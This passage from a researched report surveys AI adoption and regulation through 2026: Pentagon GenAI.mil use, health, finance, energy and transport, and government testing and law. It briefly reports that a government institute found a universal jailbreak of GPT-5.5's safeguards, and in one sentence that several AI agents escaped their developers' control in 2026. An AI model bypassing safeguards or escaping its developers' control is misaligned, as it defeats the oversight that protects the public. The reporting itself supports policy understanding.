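Other published figures blur the differences between access, occasional use and regular use. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by" 3 million people, which is the number with access. In June, Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reported 1.5 million daily users, three times Mazol's later figure for near-daily use. In September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported an official's claim of more than 2 million users in a single week, although Mazol had just given a total of 1.7 million. Mazol's numbers are the most useful because they separate occasional from regular users, but they too are estimates.

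By April, staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 AI agents. Nobody has published how many are still in use. A Pentagon task force is working on the harder problem of changing routines in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026).

Orders from senior leaders have not removed every delay. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a target to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. In June the company expected the launch in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing and only for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) reported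 in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. That was almost seven months after the announcement, far longer than the 30-day target, although adding a new supplier may take longer than updating an approved model.

Mazol said that the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it has asked Congress to pay for secure ones. The Pentagon therefore still depends on the budget process that slows civilian agencies.

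### Wartime adaptation in Ukraine

Ukraine has adapted much faster since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, at least with drones. Its soldiers began with civilian models and then used huge numbers of small attack drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Russian forces learned to jam the radio link. Engineers responded with software that locks onto the target and guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are rough because hits are hard to verify in combat.

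The war gave Ukraine a strong motive to adopt drones quickly, but the type of equipment also mattered. An attack drone usually flies once, so a unit may replace its whole stock within weeks, while airlines need decades to replace their fleets. Soldiers could also report failures to small manufacturers within days. Larger organisational changes took longer, and Ukraine did not create a separate branch for unmanned systems until 2024.

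### Dependence on suppliers

About 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI in early 2025, when it relied on models developed in-house. Commercial models made much wider use possible, but also gave their makers some control over what the military could do. In 2018, Google declined to renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon after its employees protested.

A dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had larger consequences. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In September an appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one, as Huamani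 (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A California judge had ruled a parallel designation unlawful a month earlier.

Replacing an AI model takes time that staff could have spent expanding its use. They have to find every system that relies on it, connect a substitute and repeat their tests. Using several suppliers reduces the risk, and GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but each new supplier needs its own security review. Russia's navy had a similar weakness in 1904, when it relied on German radio equipment.

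### Defence and civilian agencies compared

The American military seems to have caught up with civilian government in using generative AI for office work, but not clearly overtaken it. In early 2025, the military had 80,000 users, less than 3% of its personnel and well below the 17% Gallup reported for public employees in 2023. The military figure probably leaves out people who used public chatbots unofficially. By September 2026, 57% of military personnel had tried GenAI.mil. If use among public employees kept growing along its 2023–2025 curve, it would have reached about 54% by then.

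That difference is too small to show a lead, especially since the Pentagon's figure, unlike Gallup's, includes people who used AI only once. But many military personnel repair vehicles or guard bases and have little use for a chatbot, so the share among office staff is probably higher than 57%.

Defence has a clearer lead over civilian agencies in operational use. Commanders now use Maven to help choose targets, one of the military's central tasks, while few civilian agencies have rebuilt a main service around AI. But still only about 3% of personnel use Maven, and there is little public evidence on how often it identifies the wrong target.

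Outsiders also know less about AI in defence, because the Pentagon does not have to publish a use case inventory. In November 2026 its spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The Pentagon's AI office had just changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office and removed all but two of its leaders from its website.

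## AI in health care, finance, energy and transport, 2010–2026

Business surveys suggest that some critical industries use AI more than the average business. In the United States, finance is well ahead and health care slightly ahead. But the surveys mostly record AI use in office work, such as writing and looking things up. Hospitals, power plants and airlines have been much slower to let AI influence decisions that could injure someone. They need evidence, often a regulator's approval, and enough staff to act on what the AI finds.

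### Business surveys

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. A dentist who uses a chatbot only to write advertisements would probably have said no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the figures from before and after the change can't be treated as a single trend.

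The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this is the new name for AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

The U.S. Census Bureau's most recent article on AI use by sector, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), covers the period to 3 May 2026 and puts AI use at 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, around 14% in retail and 19.8% across the economy. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, which uses a supplement to the same Census Bureau survey, gives about 20% for health care and less than 10% for transport.

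By autumn, health care seemed to have moved ahead of businesses overall in using AI, but results for a single sector vary from one survey to the next. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the Bureau's data, shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Averaged over 12 weeks, the sector's lead had fallen from 2.9 percentage points to 1.8. In the second survey after the October rewording, 25.3% of the sector's businesses used AI, compared with 25.0% of all businesses. The sector also includes child care, and nursing homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

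Other measures put health care lower. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index based on what companies pay AI suppliers, in which health care ranks below manufacturing and retail. In a March 2026 Census survey, health workers also reported using AI at work less than people in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Among critical industries, transport probably lags in adopting AI, but finance does not. Health care businesses are about as likely as others to use some AI, but their staff probably use it less than workers elsewhere.

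The change of wording in 2025 nearly doubled measured AI use but barely affected the measured pace of adoption. Assuming every business eventually uses AI, logistic curves fitted to the old series and to the new series from November 2025 to early October 2026 both give a spread time of about nine years, close to the eight years for electronic hospital records. Businesses have also been good at predicting their own use over the next six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that at the start of 2025 about 9% planned to be using AI by the middle of the year, and that actual use matched those plans.

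Surveys disagree far more about how many businesses use AI at all. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The table compares its results with those of official surveys, including one by the ONS, Britain's statistics office.

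| Survey | Businesses covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms, all counted equally | 18% |
| Same survey | US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms | 78% |
| Same survey | UK firms | 71% |
| UK business department, January to April 2026 | UK businesses | 32% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | 35% |

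Firm size explains part of the gap, because large firms use AI more and a simple count gives a corner shop as much weight as a bank. The ONS adds that senior executives count any AI technology used anywhere in the firm, while the lower estimates reflect use in particular functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the Census study behind the first two rows, had a response rate of only about 10%, which weakens the official American figures.

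The surveys are much more consistent in finding that most firms use AI lightly. Executives in the NBER survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years, though they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of American firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In the British ONS survey, only 10% of adopters said they used AI extensively.

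The UK business department's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that use of AI rose from 16% of businesses to 32% in a year, and stood at 39% in finance. Half of adopters reported a modest rise in productivity. They make up 16% of all businesses, not far from the one in ten in the NBER survey. Only 14% considered their AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

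### Health care

American hospitals widely adopted Epic's sepsis model, an AI tool, before anyone outside the company had shown that it worked. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment helps. Epic sells electronic record systems, and its model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on, which required almost no new investment because they had recently installed the record systems.

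In April 2020, weeks after its first COVID-19 patients arrived, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The following year, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the university published a study of 38,455 hospital stays. The model had flagged 18% of them but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A later study in two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, concluded that random alerts would have avoided flagging patients without sepsis about as well as the model did. The alerts were live during that study, so they may have distorted the result by changing how doctors treated patients.

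The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients by risk better than the first. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 for the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported 0.82 to 0.92 for the second, based on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems.

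Even a model that ranks patients well by risk produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% are true. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar figure, 14.5%, for the second version of the model. But the model rescores patients throughout their stay, and nurses have to respond each time. Evaluating every prediction separately lowered the AUC to 0.62 and showed about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital can switch the model on in a day, but it gains little unless it tests the model on its own patients, chooses a sensible threshold and decides who will respond.

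Epic's model reached hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA said in 2022 that it considered such software a device, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis test from another company. It has been quicker to authorise AI for medical images. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. It cleared most of them because they were similar enough to a device already on the market, a route that rarely requires a trial to test whether patients do better. Since late 2024, manufacturers have also been able to get planned updates to a model approved in advance, instead of applying again for each one.

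The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from a Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software first scored each scan's risk, and only the highest-risk scans went to two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings and no increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

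The trial's main measure was how many cancers doctors diagnosed between screenings, because screening missed many of these. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. In groups of about 53,000 women each, that is roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial showed that AI support was no worse on this measure, and it may well be better.

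The software would have saved no readings if hospitals had kept two radiologists reading every scan. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each scan, so they can't save as many readings this way. The trial also shows how long it takes to gather good medical evidence. The first women enrolled in 2021, and the researchers had to wait about two years after each screening to count the cancers that appeared before the next one.

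Ambient scribes, which record a consultation and write up the notes, spread much faster because a mistake in a draft is easier to catch and the doctor signs the final note. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems, found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That study had no comparison group, but randomised trials have also found that scribes reduce doctors' mental workload. Whether they save time is less clear. A review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found an average saving, but the estimate was so uncertain that scribes might make no difference or take up more time. Doctors complained that electronic records made them write too much, so reducing that work is valuable even if it doesn't shorten their day.

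Utah has gone further and let AI make some medical decisions. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 allows software from a company called Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Oversight loosens in stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
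| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The software can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, so most mistakes would do little harm. Even if physicians found no serious mistakes in all 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170, which would be tolerable for acne cream but not for blood thinners. The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. A renewal is easier to automate than a new prescription because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

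### Finance

Banks adopted machine learning early, and card companies have used neural networks to detect fraud since the early 1990s. Fraud detection suits AI because a bank sees millions of transactions, soon learns which ones were fraudulent, and can easily unblock a card it blocked by mistake.

In October 2026 the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another British regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warn that different firms took part each time. The 86% is more than twice the 39% that the UK business department found in finance, probably because the department's sample includes small brokers and advisers as well as large banks and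 insurers.

The regulators also asked firms how much freedom they gave AI agents, and 105 answered. The categories overlap because one firm may use several kinds of agent.

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Acting within fixed rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, but with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Acting broadly with little human involvement | 2% |

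Most agents helped with office work or programming. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Firms have good reason to be careful with these tasks. A bank that gives an agent control of payments could lose money as quickly as the American firm Knight Capital did in 2012, when a faulty update to its conventional trading software cost it about $440 million in 45 minutes.

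Regulation does not seem to be the main obstacle. In late 2025, British banks and insurers told the Bank of England's supervisory arm that they saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Large banks already had to get statistical models independently checked before relying on them, so they could apply the same process to AI. Regulators have mostly added advice, such as the examples of good and poor practice in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026).

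In the 2026 survey, 94% of firms had a firmwide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems. Firms also rely more on outside suppliers, which provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. If a supplier changes its model and this causes a problem, a bank that does not monitor the model may first hear about it from customers.

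### Energy

Power companies were also early users of neural networks, which they used to predict demand. By 1998, 35 utilities in the United States and Canada were using a forecasting program sponsored by the industry's research institute. Forecasting is a low-risk use because operators keep spare generating capacity to cover errors and learn the next day how accurate the forecast was. More recently, grid companies have used machine learning to predict wind and solar power and to find damaged equipment in drone photographs.

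AI may also shorten the queue to join the grid. New power stations in the United States often wait years for engineers to study how they would affect the network. In April 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced a project with Google to speed up applications to connect. The AI collects and checks documents, and engineers still decide whether a connection is safe.

Control of the grid is harder to hand over to AI. Devices called relays already disconnect damaged lines automatically within a fraction of a second, but they follow settings that engineers can test in advance. A learned controller would choose among thousands of possible actions in situations that may never have occurred before. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents manage a simulated network. Researchers can test agents in a simulator without risking real blackouts, but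 success there does not prove that an agent would cope with faulty sensors or a storm that the simulator's designers did not anticipate.

Nuclear operators have followed the same order. In late 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing a generative AI system that searches the plant's technical documents. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, announced in 2025 that it would use Microsoft's AI to draft parts of licence applications. Paperwork took up much of the review of Oconee's digital protection system, so faster drafting might shorten one of the delays in modernising a plant.

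The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began planning for AI before plants asked to use it in safety systems. Its 2023 strategy ranks uses by autonomy, from software that gives people information to machines that make decisions without them. In 2024 American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly advised developers to apply existing safety principles, with more scrutiny where a failure would do more harm or people would have less chance to step in. Applying those principles to neural networks will be hard. The Commission had worried that one software bug could disable every copy of a protection system at once, and identical copies of a neural network have the same weakness. Engineers also can't find the bug by reading a neural network line by line.

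The nuclear regulators therefore have a general position but little experience applying it to safety systems that use machine learning. Plants with analogue controls would also have to install digital equipment before they could connect AI to it.

### Transport

Driverless taxis are the main case of a private company giving AI full control of a dangerous machine among the public. Google began its driverless car project in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, a first-use lag of 11 years. By the end of 2025, it was using about 2,500 cars to provide several hundred thousand paid rides a week in a handful of American cities.

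American law let companies start driverless services without a long review. Car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and regulators can order a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe. States set the rules for driverless operation. Arizona required little, while California required permits from two agencies. A company could begin in one suburb, collect evidence and expand. Britain chose to approve the technology first, passing a law on automated vehicles in 2024 and planning to bring the full system into force in 2027.

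Waymo's safety record is good so far. A 2025 study by the company's own researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. That distance is too short to compare death rates. US crashes kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance studied.

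Regulators can also withdraw permission to operate quickly. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said the company had withheld information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in 2024.

Even driverless cars depend on people in unusual situations. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo had enough workers for a normal day, but so many requests arrived at once that they could not keep up. Some cars stood still and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

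Machine learning has been slower to reach airliners because regulators have to approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. Under the usual method, a manufacturer lists what the software must do, links every piece of code to one of those requirements, and tests each one. A neural network does not fit this method because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

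Engineers designing an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft calculated the best manoeuvre for a huge number of situations. The resulting table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for a lot of aircraft equipment. In 2016 researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes. Because a network might give a wrong answer in situations that fell between those in the table, another team developed a way to prove mathematically that it would never do certain things, such as advise a turn towards a nearby aircraft. The method worked for small networks with a few inputs, but such proofs are much harder for a network that interprets camera images.

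The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first AI plan in 2020 and expected the first approvals around 2025, starting with systems that assist pilots. In November 2025 it was still consulting on its first detailed proposal for judging whether AI is trustworthy. The proposal covered systems that assist people or work alongside them. The Federal Aviation Administration published a plan in 2024 and intends to start with less critical uses. It treats a model that engineers freeze before installation differently from one that keeps learning in flight. A frozen model is easier to approve because the aircraft uses the same version that regulators tested.

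Aviation regulators have accepted much automation when they could test it by the usual method. In 2020 the FAA approved a Garmin system, which uses conventional software, that can land a small aircraft by itself if the pilot is incapacitated. The long life of airliners will further delay AI built into their controls, but not separate advisory systems.

### Software flaws and the repair backlog

All of these industries run on software with undiscovered security flaws, and AI has become very good at finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months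 ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

The organisations got access quickly, but repairs have been slow. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 AI-found flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had a confirmed repair. The backlog is large, though the true share of repaired flaws may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic.

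After AI finds a flaw in software, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could use it, change the code, check that the change breaks nothing else, and release a new version. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies depend on. If a project receives 50 valid reports a month and its volunteers can repair 20, it will have 360 unrepaired flaws after a year. A model that finds more flaws would only add to that backlog. False reports also take up maintainers' time. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of poor AI-written submissions.

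AI can also write fixes for security flaws, and well-staffed companies have sped up their repairs. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Unlike a small project, Microsoft has engineers and automated tests to check each change. Maintainers can also set priorities, since attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to a 2026 report in Clubic, though nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws those will be.

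A software fix protects users only once they install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, many of which had not installed the fix. Hospitals can't restart a scanner in the middle of an examination, and some medical equipment needs the manufacturer's approval before anyone changes its software. Power plants may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a fix. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix changed, and AI makes that comparison faster. A surge in published fixes could therefore put critical industries in more danger for a while, unless they find the staff and downtime to install them.

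## How quickly lawmakers and regulators have come to understand AI

Governments learned to test advanced AI models sooner than they agreed on laws for them. Britain had a specialist institute within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and within two years that institute was testing unreleased models. But by December 2026 the United States still had no general law on advanced models, and the European Union had postponed its rules for high-risk AI to the end of 2027 or later.

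Heavy use of AI does not prove that a government understands it, and neither does a new law, as the weak steamboat Act of 1838 showed. Four better signs are visible from outside:

- *Expert staff*: the government employs people who could build the technology or find its faults.
- *Testing*: those people can examine a system themselves, without relying on its maker's account.
- *Rules that fit*: the categories in the law match how the technology works.
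- *Revision*: officials change the rules when evidence shows a fault in them.

| Sign | Early example for advanced AI | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | British and American institutes, November 2023 | 1 year |
| Testing | Joint British and American test of an unreleased Claude model, autumn 2024 | About 2 years |
| Rules that fit | EU rules for general-purpose models take effect, August 2025 | Under 3 years |
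| Revision | EU amends its AI Act, June 2026 | About 3.5 years |

These dates are for the fastest governments, and most governments have no testers. The late starting point also makes the delays look shorter. OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write fluent text in 2020, and counting from its release would add almost two and a half years to every row.

### The British and American institutes

British ministers announced an AI task force in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the US Commerce Department announced its own institute the same month. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Both governments could move quickly because they didn't need a new law. They hired researchers, and the leading companies agreed to let them test models.

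An institute without a law behind it is also easy to weaken. The American institute is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Technology companies reportedly spent twice that annual budget on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

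The centre has also lost two directors. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. It has continued some work, though. In October the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

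That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The findings are unpublished, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

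### What government testers could not check

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute rated it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. When the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from getting such help, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing them, within six hours.

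OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but Transformer reported that the institute could not properly test the final version. The fix may well have worked. The institute had enough skill to find a serious fault in less than a day, but it had no power to delay the release until it had checked the fix.

Access also varied between agencies. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model that month, Britain's institute was among the few organisations outside the United States that could use it. Foreign central banks and intelligence agencies worried about being left out. In the American government, the National Security Agency reportedly had the model, but the agency that defends civilian federal networks did not.

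The largest gap concerns models that companies use internally. A company may run a new model for months before selling it, or never sell it, but most government testing is tied to a release. After several AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into internal use.

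### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring, and required little more than transparency for others.

That approach suits a program that only ranks job applicants. A language model can rank applicants, write poems or help plan a cyberattack, and its maker can't know which of these a customer will choose. Negotiators had begun to discuss such models before ChatGPT, but its success made the problem urgent. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). Makers must document these models, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and report incidents.

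By default, a model belongs to the most powerful group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. The rule is easy to apply but already dated, because developers can now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law.

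Late technical standards delayed the EU AI Act more than the negotiations did. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate accuracy means in practice. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these standards. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

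| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

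The EU set the last two dates in June 2026. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member states gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The whole process will have taken more than seven years.

Only part of this counts as learning about AI. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the standards weren't ready. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU delayed the rules without fixing their excessive demands on high-risk systems. That criticism is fair of the postponement, since delaying a badly designed requirement does not improve it.

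The same amendments banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. In January the EU was investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. If that scandal prompted the ban, legislators took about five months to respond to new evidence of harm, although the ban didn't take effect until December.

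### American law after the 2026 elections

The American government has mostly acted through presidential orders. In October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which, among other things, required developers to report safety tests of their largest models. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

In June 2026, two months after Mythos appeared, Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to be "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

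The government acted much more forcefully than the order suggested. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objects that these actions amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

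These events suggest that officials now take dangerous capabilities seriously, but they offer little evidence of how well officials measure them. The White House finished its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models by it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments.

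Congress has considered many AI proposals. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). That could give the testing centre a firmer legal basis. By September more members were willing to regulate AI, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and Trump remained opposed.

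The Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A new law will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

For now, state laws are the main binding American rules on advanced AI models. California's governor vetoed a bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed a less strict one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both laws rely mainly on companies' own disclosures.

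### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law can. A weak version of this claim is almost trivially true, because legislators rarely write rules for something that doesn't exist. The history of AI so far does not support the stronger claim that the law always arrives too late to matter.

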